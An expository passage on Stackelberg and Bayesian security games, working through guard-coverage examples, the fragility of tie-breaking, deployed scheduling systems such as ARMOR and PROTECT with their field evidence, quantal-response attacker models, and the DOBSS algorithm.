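All of this assumes that the leader can commit to a mixed strategy. Committing to a single action can be disastrous. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a leader who commits to rock loses because the follower can respond with paper.

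### Guarding targets

Most Stackelberg models of physical security are security games, in which the defender has too few guards to protect every target and the attacker chooses one to attack. Each side's payoff depends only on which target the attacker chooses and whether that target has a guard. A guard at the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

A full list of guard assignments quickly becomes unmanageable. With 20 guards and 100 targets, there are more than 500 billion billion assignments. But if each guard can protect any one target, the defender only needs to choose each target's coverage, meaning the probability that it is guarded. If target t has coverage c, the defender's expected payoff from an attack there is c times the payoff for a guarded attack plus (1 − c) times the payoff for an unguarded one. The attacker's expected payoff is calculated the same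 way from the attacker's own payoffs.

*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four targets and two guards. The first two columns of payoffs below come from that example and list the guarded payoff before the unguarded one. The last column is the defender's expected payoff if the attacker chooses that target, given the coverage shown.

| Target | Defender | Attacker | Coverage | Defender's expected payoff |
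|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | 1/2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1, −2 | −4, 2 | 1/3 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0, −3 | −4, 4 | 1/2 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −2, −10 | −5, 10 | 2/3 | −4.67 |

One way to find this coverage is to keep reducing the value of the attacker's best option. With no guards, the attacker would choose target 4 and get 10. Coverage of 0.4 there reduces this to 4, the value of target 3. The defender then adds coverage to both targets until each is worth 2, the value of target 2. The defender covers all three until each is worth 1, the value of target 1, and then covers all four. The two guards are fully used when every target is worth 0 to the attacker.

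The attacker is therefore indifferent among all four targets. In the strong equilibrium, the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour by choosing target 1, and the defender gets −0.5. If the attacker chooses target 4 instead, the defender gets −4.67. With the favourable tie-break, randomising gains the defender 1.5 over the best fixed assignment, which puts the guards at targets 3 and 4, so the attacker chooses target 2 and the defender gets −2. If every target has coverage of 1/2, the attacker chooses target 4 and the defender gets −6.

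To carry out the plan, the defender needs assignments whose probabilities add up to the right coverage for each target. For example, the defender can guard targets 1 and 3 with probability 1/3, targets 2 and 4 with probability 1/3, targets 1 and 4 with probability 1/6, and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/6.

Scheduling limits make this step harder. In a second version of the example, each guard protects two targets at once. The first guard can take either 1 and 2 or 3 and 4, while the second can take either 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. Every combination protects one target twice and leaves another unguarded, even though the guards have enough capacity for all four. The defender therefore has to assign probabilities to whole schedules, and there can be a huge number of them. Sinha and colleagues mention a model of airport passenger screening with more than 10³³ defender strategies. One way to solve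 such games is to start with a few strategies and keep adding others that would improve the solution.

### What if the attacker isn't watching?

A defender may not know whether the attacker has studied the defences. Undercover officers are hard to observe, and some attackers won't go to the trouble. If the attacker hasn't looked, the two sides are really playing a normal form game, for which the Stackelberg strategy may be a bad choice. Conitzer uses this example, with the leader choosing the row:

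| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the only Nash equilibrium is Up and Left, which gives the leader 1. If the leader commits to choosing each row half the time, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, and the leader gets 2.5 on average if the follower chooses Right. But a follower who can't see the commitment and expects Up will choose Left, and the leader will get only 0.5 on average.

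*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) proves that this conflict disappears in many games about guarding targets. If a guard who can protect a group of targets can also protect any smaller part of that group, and the attacker attacks only one target, then every strong Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also part of a Nash equilibrium.

The proof uses the fact that, in these games, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. Suppose a Stackelberg strategy didn't minimize it. The defender could then rearrange the guards to increase coverage of every target most attractive to the attacker, while keeping those targets equally attractive and more attractive than the rest. An attack on any of them would do less harm than before, so the original strategy couldn't have been the best commitment. The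 rearrangement may require a guard to skip part of a schedule, so the proof needs the condition that allows this.

The four-target example meets this condition and a further one that makes the defender's strategy unique, so the coverage in the table is the defender's only Stackelberg strategy and only Nash strategy. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker chooses targets 1 and 2 about 41% of the time each, target 3 about 14% and target 4 about 5%. The defender's expected payoff is then −1.32, compared with −0.5 in the Stackelberg solution, but changing the coverage wouldn't improve it.

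Scheduling limits can break the link, as in Korzhyk and colleagues' example of one guard who must protect either both targets 1 and 2 or both targets 3 and 4. The payoffs for guarded targets are again listed first.

| Target | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 9 | 2, 5 |
| 2 | −2, −3 | 3, 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The attacker never wants target 3 or 4, so in the Nash equilibrium the guard always protects targets 1 and 2. This makes target 2 more attractive than target 1, and the defender gets −2. A defender who commits sends the guard to targets 3 and 4 half the time, because that keeps target 1 as attractive as target 2. If the attacker then chooses target 1, the defender gets 9.5. Air marshals face this kind of limit because they have to fly complete tours. In principle, a marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but the attacker would have to believe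 that the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking.

The defender's best strategy under commitment can also differ from its Nash equilibrium strategy when the attacker attacks several targets at once. Another example from the same paper has two attacks, one guard and three targets. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked without a guard and 10 if it is attacked with one. For each of the other targets, the defender loses 3 without a guard and nothing with one. A committed defender guards target 1 two thirds of the time so that the attacker will choose the other two, and has an expected payoff of −5. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender takes the attack on target 1 as given. A guard there would reduce the loss by only 1, but could reduce it by 3 elsewhere, so the defender leaves target 1 unguarded and has an expected payoff of −12.5.

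Korzhyk and colleagues then tested many settings, generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each. When the attacker attacked one target and the guards had to follow fixed schedules, the Stackelberg strategy generally failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and this share fell to zero as the number of schedules grew. It failed much more often with two or three attacks. The defender's uncertainty about whether anyone is watching therefore matters less against a lone attacker than against a coordinated group.

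They also sketch a model in which the attacker observes the defender's strategy with a known probability. A strategy that is both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy remains an equilibrium choice whatever that probability is. If no strategy is both, the right one may be neither, and they leave computing it efficiently to later work.

One advantage of commitment is that an attacker who sees the defender's strategy needs to know only their own payoffs to respond to it. In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker must also know the defender's payoffs. The defender must know the attacker's payoffs to find the best commitment, and a defender who is unsure of them needs a Bayesian version of the game.

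### How fragile is the best commitment?

In both the alarm game and the four-target example, the best commitment leaves the attacker indifferent. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this is typical. They call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the attacker has another best response that would leave the defender worse off. If both players' payoffs are drawn from continuous distributions, then with probability one the best commitment is unique and either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

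The leader's mixed strategies divide into regions according to which follower action is a best response. Within each region the leader's payoff is linear, so its maximum is at a corner. A corner is either a pure strategy or lies on a boundary between regions, where the follower has at least two best responses. The tie is harmless only if the leader values those responses equally, which has probability zero when payoffs are drawn at random. In the alarm game, the defender would value them equally only if a breach did not lower the defender's payoff.

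The gap between the good and bad outcomes of the tie is rarely small. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability of getting a mixed solution with a gap of at most Δ is at most proportional to Δ/W. The gap is 0.83 in the alarm game and 4.17 in the four-target example. Zero-sum games are an exception. The gap there is zero, because when the follower is indifferent between two responses, the leader is too.

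The theorem applies to payoffs drawn at random, but payoffs in security games are structured. For example, every assignment that guards the attacked target gives the same payoffs. A result that holds with probability one for random payoffs can fail in such special cases. However, Guo and colleagues independently describe ties as a recurring feature of security games. Good algorithms avoid putting more guards on a target than it needs, so they usually leave several targets equally attractive to the attacker. The instability is therefore a practical concern even where the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

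Defenders can still use mixed strategies. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that, in almost all games, the leader can get as close as they like to the strong equilibrium payoff even if every tie goes against them. In the four-target example, the defender can reduce the coverage of target 1 from 0.5 to 0.49 and divide the difference equally among the other three targets. The attacker then strictly prefers target 1, and the defender gets −0.51 instead of −0.5.

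### How far to move from the tie

A tiny shift is enough only if the attacker makes no mistakes, however small. After the shift to 0.49, target 1 is worth only 0.07 more to the attacker than target 4. An attacker who misjudges the payoffs by that much may choose target 4, and the defender would then get −4.64. Bulinski and colleagues make the same point about commitments too close to an unstable optimum.

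A more cautious defender would leave a wider margin. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) formalizes this idea by letting the follower choose any action whose payoff is within δ of the best and having the leader plan for the one that is worst for the leader. In the four-target example, the defender can make target 1 a full unit better for the attacker than any other target with coverage of about 0.29, 0.43, 0.57 and 0.71. This slightly lowers the defender's expected payoff, to −0.71, but avoids the risk of −4.67.

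In the alarm game, a margin takes up a larger share of the defender's gain from commitment. To make attacking worse than waiting by δ, the defender has to raise the alarm with probability (5 + δ)/6. A margin of 0.4 means raising it nine times in ten, for a payoff of −0.9. A margin of 1 means always raising it, which gives −1 and eliminates the advantage over the Nash equilibrium. The right margin depends on how badly attackers misjudge their options, which researchers have to learn from behaviour. Bulinski and colleagues also warn that robust methods don't scale well to large games.

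Scheduling limits can rule out even the tiny shift. Guo and colleagues give an example with four targets and a single guard, in which the strong equilibrium gives the defender −1/3 if the attacker chooses target 2. If the guard could protect any target separately, the defender could cover target 2 slightly less and the others slightly more. With the schedules in the example, every small change makes some other target more attractive than target 2. The defender can achieve at best about −2/3 near the equilibrium strategy, but can get close to −1/2 with a quite different strategy that uses the first and last schedules about half the time each.

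Guo and colleagues therefore propose an "inducible" Stackelberg equilibrium, which maximises the payoff the defender can secure through small adjustments. It always exists, and finding it is not fundamentally harder than finding a strong equilibrium. They point out that an agency that relies on the strong equilibrium's optimistic payoff might buy too few guards, or the wrong kind. Collins and colleagues suggest that the payoff in a computed Stackelberg equilibrium can be a meaningful predictor of what the defender will get. For a strong equilibrium, this is reasonable only if the defender has checked that a small adjustment can break the attacker's tie in the defender's favour.

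## Stackelberg schedules tested on real attackers

Police, air marshals and coastguards have used schedules computed from Stackelberg games since 2007. Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California developed much of the software. These deployments are the best opportunity to see how well the theory works against real people, but they have produced less evidence than their number might suggest.

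### What the systems schedule

ARMOR, the first of them, assigns vehicle checkpoints to the roads into Los Angeles International Airport and dog patrols to its eight terminals. The airport police began using it for checkpoints in August 2007 and for dogs that November. Pita, Jain and colleagues describe how it works in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*. An officer enters the number of checkpoints and the time slots, and the program computes the best mixed strategy against several types of attacker, then draws the schedule at random from that strategy. The largest game for the dog patrols gave the police 784 possible actions. Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint, though they rarely do. Frequent changes would alter the probabilities and undo the benefit of computing them, so the program warns officers about some changes.

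IRIS places US air marshals on flights and went into pilot use in October 2009. The size of the problem makes scheduling difficult, since each marshal has to fly a complete tour and every flight needs four payoffs. *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, by Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, describes a test on one week's 2,571 flights, which would have required 10,284 payoffs. Users instead scored features that many flights share, which took 114 entries.

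PROTECT has scheduled Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. TRUSTS schedules fare inspections on the Los Angeles Metro, where a large fraction of riders might consider not paying, according to the paper *TRUSTS*. PAWS plans ranger patrols against poachers.

It is hard to establish which of these systems are still running, and the sources here don't show that the American ones are still in use in 2026. Tambe said in Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* that ARMOR was still operating five years after its launch. By 2016 ARMOR had moved to Armorway, a company run by his former students, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016). In 2018 Sinha and colleagues described IRIS as in use, PROTECT as deployed in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports, and PAWS as part of ranger operations. They listed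 TRUSTS only as a system that researchers had evaluated.

### Counting attacks that never happen

A good schedule catches some attackers and deters others. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, point out that measuring deterrence would require a count of the attacks that security prevented from starting, which nobody has. An airport could compare days with the system on to days with it off, but they consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst. Terrorist attacks are also so rare that the comparison would take a very long time to show anything.

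The easiest way to evaluate schedules is to compare their payoffs in the model. By this measure, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protect the airport better than six teams assigned to terminals uniformly at random. But ARMOR chooses the schedule with the highest payoff in the model, so it can't lose such a comparison. The size of the gap is informative only if the payoffs are right and attackers respond as the model assumes. Taylor and colleagues varied one of those assumptions and found that the defender's payoff in the dog-patrol game hardly changed whether the attacker broke ties in the defender's favour, at random or against the defender. The four-target example shows that this doesn't hold for every game.

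Records from the airport are harder to interpret. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues write in *Security Applications* that police reported more arrests for offences such as drug violations and concealed firearms after the airport began using ARMOR. In January 2009 alone, seven checkpoint stops turned up firearms. Taylor and colleagues call these figures encouraging but not conclusive, then suggest that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers "at a high rate". The figures don't support that suggestion, because someone with a gun in the car may not plan to attack an airport, and nobody knows how many guns got through.

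The comparison with earlier practice is also flawed because the number of checkpoints changed along with the schedule. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and rotated its location in a fixed order that anyone could have learned. Afterwards they moved checkpoints during the day, and a larger budget let them run several at once. More checkpoints would probably have produced more arrests under any schedule.

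In Boston, the Coast Guard compared its patrols before and after PROTECT. The old patrols followed a weekly pattern, with few on one day and a peak on another, and crews didn't consistently visit the most valuable areas more often. The Coast Guard reported that the new schedules removed such patterns and increased patrols of high-value sites. This is good evidence that PROTECT changed how the boats patrolled, which is a necessary step, but the comparison didn't measure how attackers respond.

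The Coast Guard also formed a mock attacker team, which assessed the port from the point of view of someone linked to al-Qaeda and found that deterrence had improved. Such a red team is one of the few ways to assess deterrence. However, the published account gives no scores, and the team had also helped to improve the guidance for boat crews, so its finding covers both changes and isn't independent of either. Crews also reported illicit activity after the change, having documented none before. That could mean better patrols, better record-keeping or more crime.

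### The Los Angeles Metro trial

Fare evasion is much easier to study than terrorism because it happens every day. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, by Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, reports the most informative field test of these schedules.

The researchers first had to deal with interruptions, because an officer who stops to write a citation misses the next train and can't follow the rest of the schedule. In their simulations, riders evade the fare if the expected penalty is below the $1.50 ticket price, so a small drop in inspections can lead many riders to start evading at once. On the Red Line, a 5% probability of delay raised evasion from 11% to 74% if officers abandoned the schedule at the first interruption. The new version therefore computes what officers should do from every station at every time, and officers who fall behind get a new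 schedule on a smartphone.

The trial ran for 21 weekdays in July and August 2013 on the Blue Line. Two-officer teams followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and uniformly random schedules on 10, without knowing which kind they had. A "capture" was a warning, a citation or an arrest.

| Per 30 minutes of patrol | Game-theoretic | Uniformly random |
|---|---|---|
| Captures | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
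| Captures per 100 passengers | 16.0 | 15.7 |

Captures rose by more than 60%. The last row, which follows from the other two, shows why. Officers were hardly more likely to catch any given passenger, but they checked many more passengers because the game-theoretic schedules sent them to busier trains and stations. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that simply standing at the busiest stations every day might have done as well over such a short trial, and say they had no time to test this. They argue for randomising because riders would eventually learn a fixed plan.

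Riders also had no time to learn the random schedule, so the trial didn't test the Stackelberg model's central claim, that attackers observe the defender's probabilities and respond to them. Delle Fave and colleagues present it as a test of the maximin strategy, which has the best worst-case outcome and gives the same schedule as the Stackelberg strategy in their zero-sum model. A longer trial would also need a measure of success other than captures, which would eventually fall if a schedule deterred evasion.

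Officers could ask for a new schedule if they thought their current location was a waste of time. They did so on eight of the ten days with random schedules and never with the game-theoretic ones. The random schedules therefore benefited from the officers' experience but still produced fewer captures.

### Poachers in Uganda and Cambodia

Poachers also act often and leave evidence, mainly snares. Sinha and colleagues report extensive evaluations of PAWS in Malaysia and in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. In 2020 Lily Xu and colleagues described larger field tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They used past patrol records to predict the risk of poaching in each area, then sent rangers to areas with different predicted risks. At both sites, rangers found more evidence of poaching where the predicted risk was higher.

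These tests support the part of PAWS that predicts where poachers will go. They don't show that a randomised patrol plan reduces poaching, because rangers who find more snares in an area may just be looking in the right place. Finding snares is still useful because rangers can remove them before they kill an animal.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Neither a poacher nor a fare evader is likely to calculate expected payoffs exactly. Quantal response is a model of a player who tends to choose better options but isn't certain to choose the best. If Uₜ is the attacker's expected payoff from target t, the probability of attacking it is

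qₜ = exp(λUₜ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ).

The parameter λ measures how precisely the attacker chooses. At λ = 0, the attacker is equally likely to choose any target, and as λ grows, the attacker comes closer to a best response. At λ = 1, the attacker is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a target as one worth one unit less.

Under the strong Stackelberg equilibrium of the four-target example, every target is worth 0 to the attacker, so a quantal attacker chooses each with probability 1/4, whatever λ is. The defender then gets about −2.08 on average, instead of the equilibrium payoff of −0.5.

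The table compares three ways to use the same two guards. The second plan makes target 1 one unit better for the attacker than any other target, and the third is approximately the best plan against a quantal attacker with λ = 1.

| Coverage of targets 1 to 4 | Payoff against a perfect attacker | Payoff against λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 | −0.50, if the tie goes the defender's way | −2.08 |
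| 0.29, 0.43, 0.57, 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.60 |
| 0.06, 0.47, 0.60, 0.87 | −0.94 | −1.08 |

The third plan leaves target 1, where the defender loses only 1 in a breach, almost unguarded and puts most of a guard on target 4, where the defender loses 10. This lowers the defender's payoff by 0.44 against a perfect attacker but raises it by 1.00 against an imprecise one.

In the alarm game, the same kind of attacker eliminates the advantage of commitment. At an alarm rate of 5/6, attacking and waiting are equally good for the attacker, so a quantal attacker attacks half the time and the defender gets −1.25. If λ is 1, the defender's best option is to raise the alarm every time, which gives a payoff of −1.

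PROTECT was the first deployed system to plan for a quantal attacker. Its designers had no data on port attacks from which to estimate λ. With the payoffs for Boston, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chose almost at random and one with λ = 4 nearly always chose the best target. The designers treated that whole range as plausible and chose 1.5, which gave the best average result across it. This value can't be carried over to other games, because doubling every payoff would halve the λ that describes the same behaviour.

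The subjective-utility version drops the assumption that attackers work out expected payoffs at all. It replaces Uₜ with a weighted sum of three things an attacker can see directly:

w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward for success + w₃ × penalty for failure.

Researchers estimate the weights from people's choices, and w₁ is negative because coverage deters attackers. Such an attacker may strongly prefer some targets to others even when their expected payoffs are equal. With illustrative weights of −10, 0.4 and 0.2, the attacker facing the equilibrium coverage picks target 2 about 42% of the time, because it is guarded least, and target 4 about 30% of the time, because its reward is large. The defender's expected payoff is then about −2.43.

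### What people do in the laboratory

The first experiments with ARMOR's schedules used a game in which players, paid according to their results, tried to steal treasure from pirates. Taylor and colleagues report that the schedules did better than uniformly random ones in every condition, whether players saw the pirates' strategy perfectly or not at all. But uniform randomisation is a weak baseline because it ignores the value of the targets.

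In 2011 Rong Yang and colleagues found that schedules designed for a quantal attacker did better against human players than those designed for a perfectly rational one. PROTECT's designers chose quantal response partly because of this result. A later method called MATCH did better still without modelling the attacker's behaviour. It limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from the best response.

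In 2013, Thanh Nguyen and colleagues tested schedules on 547 people who played 11,102 games. Schedules based on the subjective-utility model beat MATCH. They also tested schedules on security intelligence experts, who played more rationally than the online workers in the main experiment. Against the experts, the subjective-utility schedules still beat those that assumed perfect rationality, but their lead over MATCH was smaller.

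These experiments are stronger evidence than anything from the airports or harbours, because the researchers could vary the schedule and hold everything else fixed. They support planning for attackers' mistakes, but they give weaker support to any particular model of those mistakes, since the ranking of quantal response and MATCH changed when researchers improved the quantal response model and fitted it to data. Ports have little of this data compared with wildlife parks that have years of patrol records.

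### Quantal commitments as insurance

In *Beyond Best Response* (August 2026), Rahman, Sayed and colleagues apply the idea to computer networks, where a defender places honeypots, fake machines that attract and expose attackers. They ask whether planning for a quantal attacker is worthwhile even if the defender has the wrong value of λ or the wrong model altogether.

The main game has 16 machines and devices with real, published vulnerabilities. Under the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender's expected payoff is −76.92, but five targets are tied for the attacker. Simulated quantal attackers spread across all five, which lowers the defender's payoff to about −77.4. Commitments designed for a quantal attacker do better in all 36 combinations of assumed and true λ, but by at most half a point.

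The gap between the defender's expected and actual payoffs can be much larger. When Rahman and colleagues scored the same vulnerabilities with an older version of the standard severity scale, the equilibrium left nine targets tied, and the defender's payoff was about −80 instead of the expected −63.

They then fixed one commitment, designed for λ = 2, and tested it against 18 simulated attackers, many of which didn't follow the quantal formula. It beat the equilibrium strategy against 12, roughly tied with it against two and lost to it against four. The losses were between 0.12 and 0.24, and came against attackers who put most or all of their effort into a single target, as the equilibrium assumes. The largest gain was 1.08, against an attacker who settled near-ties in the way that hurt the defender most. The comparison with insurance is fair because the losses were small, though most of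 the gains were small too.

The headline gains of 46% to 175% are less useful. They come from a separate set of 25 games with rescaled payoffs, and a percentage change in a payoff depends on where the modeller sets zero on the payoff scale. Adding 50 to each of the defender's payoffs would change the percentage without changing the game.

The comparison also favors the quantal approach because its main alternative is the exact equilibrium strategy, which a careful defender would adjust before using. Rahman and colleagues cite MATCH but don't test it. They do explain why a tiny adjustment won't help. To make a quantal attacker clearly prefer one target, the defender has to create a gap of roughly 1/λ in the attacker's expected payoffs, which requires moving a meaningful amount of resources.

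The simulations use values of λ from experiments on physical security, where λ was typically between 0.5 and 2. Payoffs in the network game run to about 100, so an attacker with λ = 2 is far more precise than one with the same λ in a game with payoffs of 5 or 10. At λ = 2, an attacker is over seven times as likely to choose one target over another if it is worth one point more. Most of the simulated attackers therefore made mistakes mainly between targets that were almost equally good, while a confused human intruder might make much larger mistakes.

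## Bayesian games, where the opponent's identity is uncertain

The alarm game has only one kind of visitor, an attacker, but most visitors to a real network are harmless. A Bayesian game can include both kinds of visitor by giving each player a private type.

John Harsanyi set out Bayesian games in a three-part paper in 1967 and 1968. In his model, chance draws the players' types from a distribution that all the players know, called the common prior. This gives a defender who doesn't know who the opponent is the same problem as a card player who can't see the opponent's hand, which game theorists already had ways to solve.

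A strategy has to specify what a player would do as each possible type, because the opponent doesn't know which one they face. Let θᵢ be player i's type, p the common prior and σᵢ(θᵢ) the mixed strategy that player i uses as that type. The strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if, for every player i, every type θᵢ and every action aᵢ,

Σ p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) uᵢ(σᵢ(θᵢ), σ₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ); θ) ≥ Σ p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ); θ),

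where both sums run over the other players' possible types. This is the Nash condition applied to each type separately, with payoffs averaged over the opponents that type might meet. At least one such equilibrium exists if the numbers of players, types and actions are finite.

### An alarm game with harmless visitors

Suppose a visitor is an attacker with probability m and otherwise harmless. A harmless visitor never attacks, so an alarm gives the defender −1 and no alarm gives 0. The payoffs against an attacker are the same as before. If attackers attack with probability q, the chance of an attack is mq. The defender's expected payoff is −1 for raising the alarm and −5mq for not raising it.

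If m is below 1/5, the defender does better by not raising the alarm even when every attacker attacks, so the defender never raises it and attackers always attack. If m is above 1/5, both sides mix. The defender is indifferent when mq = 1/5, so attackers attack with probability q = 1/(5m). The defender still raises the alarm with probability 5/6, which makes attackers indifferent.

Breaches are therefore more common when attackers are rarer. If one visitor in ten is an attacker, one visit in ten ends in a breach, but if half of visitors are attackers, only one visit in thirty does. In the first case, the defender does better by accepting the breaches, which gives a payoff of −0.5, than by raising constant alarms, which would give −1.

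A defender who can commit to an alarm rate has two sensible options. Raising the alarm five times in six deters every attacker and gives the defender a payoff of −5/6, while never raising it gives −5m. Raising the alarm at that rate is better if m is above 1/6, so commitment lowers the threshold.

| Share of attackers | Without commitment: alarm rate, defender's payoff | With commitment: alarm rate, defender's payoff |
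|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0, −0.50 | 0, −0.50 |
| 18% | 0, −0.90 | 5/6, −0.83 |
| 50% | 5/6, −1 | 5/6, −0.83 |
| 100% | 5/6, −1 | 5/6, −0.83 |

*A Bayesian game approach for intrusion detection in wireless ad hoc networks* (Liu, Comaniciu and Man, 2006) presents an early security model of this kind. Devices in these networks pass on each other's traffic without a central base station, and running an intrusion detection system drains a device's battery. The defender has to decide whether to monitor a neighbour that may be malicious. The one-shot equilibrium has the same form as in the extended alarm game. When the neighbour is unlikely enough to be malicious, the defender doesn't monitor and a malicious neighbour always attacks. Otherwise, both sides mix. Liu and colleagues consider a repeated version more realistic because the defender can revise their opinion of a neighbour as the game goes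 on.

### What a detector adds

The rule for revising such an opinion is Bayes' rule. Suppose one visitor in ten is an attacker, and a detector flags 90% of attackers and 5% of harmless visitors, perhaps because attackers usually probe a network before deciding what to do. The probability that a flagged visitor is an attacker is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 2/3.

For a visitor the detector doesn't flag, the probability falls to about 1%.

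The detector also changes what attackers do. Suppose they don't know whether it has flagged them. In equilibrium, the defender raises the alarm for about 93% of flagged visitors and never for the others. An attacker has a 90% chance of being flagged, so the overall chance of meeting an alarm is again 5/6. Attackers attack 30% of the time. Since a flagged visitor is an attacker with probability 2/3, the chance that a flagged visitor attacks is 2/3 × 0.3 = 1/5, which makes the defender indifferent about raising the alarm. The defender's payoff rises from −0.5 to −0.15.

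The same detector would be useless if only one visitor in a hundred were an attacker. A flagged visitor would then have a 15% chance of being an attacker, which is below 1/5, so the defender would do better to ignore the flag. The detector can affect the defender's decision only if more than one visitor in 73 is an attacker.

### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and the patient attacker

When a game has several steps, a player's moves can reveal something about their type, and a clever player takes this into account. The usual solution concept for such games is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It requires each player's strategy to be optimal given their beliefs at every point in the game, including points that equilibrium play never reaches. It also requires beliefs to follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

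Suppose a visitor comes to the network twice and one visitor in ten is an attacker. The defender discovers any attack once the visit is over, and every payoff is twice as large on the second visit. An attacker who strikes on the first visit gains 5, since the defender isn't raising alarms. But the defender then knows the visitor is an attacker, so the second visit becomes the original alarm game, in which an attacker's expected gain is 0. An attacker who waits looks like any other visitor, so the defender still puts the chance of facing an attacker at 10% and raises no alarm, and the attacker gains 10 on the second visit.

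In the only perfect Bayesian equilibrium, therefore, attackers wait and then attack. The defender learns nothing from the first visit, because attackers and harmless visitors behave the same way. An organisation that relaxes its checks on accounts with a clean history is vulnerable to this strategy.

Advanced persistent threats depend on patience. *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) models one as a Bayesian game with several stages in which both sides have types. The user is either legitimate or adversarial, and the defender is either sophisticated or primitive. At each stage, each side sees what the other did in the previous stage and updates its beliefs about the other's type. A single suspicious action proves little, since legitimate users also encrypt their traffic or connect through the anonymity network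 Tor.

If bₖ(θ) is the belief at stage k that the opponent has type θ, and σₖ(a | θ) is the probability that this type takes action a, then the belief after seeing a is

bₖ₊₁(θ) = σₖ(a | θ) bₖ(θ) / Σ σₖ(a | θ′) bₖ(θ′),

where the sum runs over all types θ′. The strategies are hard to compute because they depend on beliefs about later stages, which in turn depend on the strategies. Huang and Zhu start with a guess at the beliefs, work out the strategies backwards from the last stage, and then use them to update the beliefs forwards from the first. They repeat this until neither side could gain more than a small amount by deviating, or until the program has run a set number of times. They accept approximate equilibria because an exact one may not exist.

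The case study is a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which engineers often use as a test case. The attacker first sends phishing emails to employees, managers or fake profiles that the defender has created, while the defender chooses whom to train. The attacker then tries to gain higher privileges on the network. The defender can restrict these privileges, but doing so inconveniences legitimate users. Finally, the attacker falsifies sensor readings to make the plant less profitable without setting off its safety alarms.

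Updating its belief helped the defender most when the initial belief was badly wrong. Early defences also made the attacker less likely to reach the last stage with high privileges. Hiding the defender's type also helped. Once the attacker thought the defender was more likely than not to be sophisticated, they attacked less, and a primitive defender could save on monitoring too.

The sophisticated defender's payoff was as much as $55,570 lower when it did not know the user's type than when both sides knew each other's types. When the defender's type was also secret, the loss fell to $35,570. Huang and Zhu describe this as a reduction of up to 64%, but it is 36% by these figures. Knowing the user's type was still better for the defender than any amount of deception.

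The model assumes that the defender sees the user's actions but not the reasons for them. Collins and colleagues accept this assumption when the defender is judging whether a visible user is malicious, but point out that it fails when attackers hide their actions. They also criticise Bayesian models of advanced persistent threats for using very few types, or for reducing an attacker's strength to a single number without units.

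### Commitment against several types

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader commits to one mixed strategy without knowing the follower's type, and each type of follower chooses its own best response. ARMOR, the scheduling system at Los Angeles airport, solved games of this kind.

Suppose every visitor in the alarm game is an attacker, but there are two types. A breach is worth 5 to a thief and 20 to a spy, and both lose 1 if they meet an alarm. An alarm rate of 5/6 deters thieves, but deterring spies takes a rate of 20/21. The defender's payoff is −20/21 if both types are deterred and −5/6 − 5s/6 if only thieves are, where s is the share of attackers who are spies. Deterring only thieves is better when fewer than one attacker in seven is a spy, so the best commitment may leave the most determined attackers undeterred.

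The defender has to decide which types to deter. The older method solves a linear program for each combination of the types' responses, which means Qᵀ programs for T types with Q possible responses each. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the best commitment is NP-hard when the follower has many possible types, so a method that is fast on every such game is unlikely to exist.

Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, introduced DOBSS, the algorithm used in ARMOR. It replaces the separate programs with one, which includes a yes-or-no variable for each response of each type. Let pᵢ be the probability of the leader's action i, π(θ) the probability of type θ, and L and F the leader's and follower's payoffs. The variable y(j, θ) is 1 if type θ responds with action j and 0 otherwise, and v(θ) is the best payoff that type can get. The program is:

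- maximise Σ π(θ) pᵢ y(j, θ) L(i, j, θ), summed over all i, j and θ
- subject to 0 ≤ v(θ) − Σᵢ pᵢ F(i, j, θ) ≤ (1 − y(j, θ)) M for every action j and type θ
- with Σᵢ pᵢ = 1, every pᵢ ≥ 0, and exactly one y(j, θ) equal to 1 for each type.

M is a very large number. If a type doesn't choose action j, the right-hand side is so large that the constraint has no effect. If the type does choose j, the right-hand side is 0, so j must give the best payoff v(θ). The objective multiplies two variables, pᵢ and y(j, θ). DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable, which gives a mixed-integer linear program that standard software can solve.

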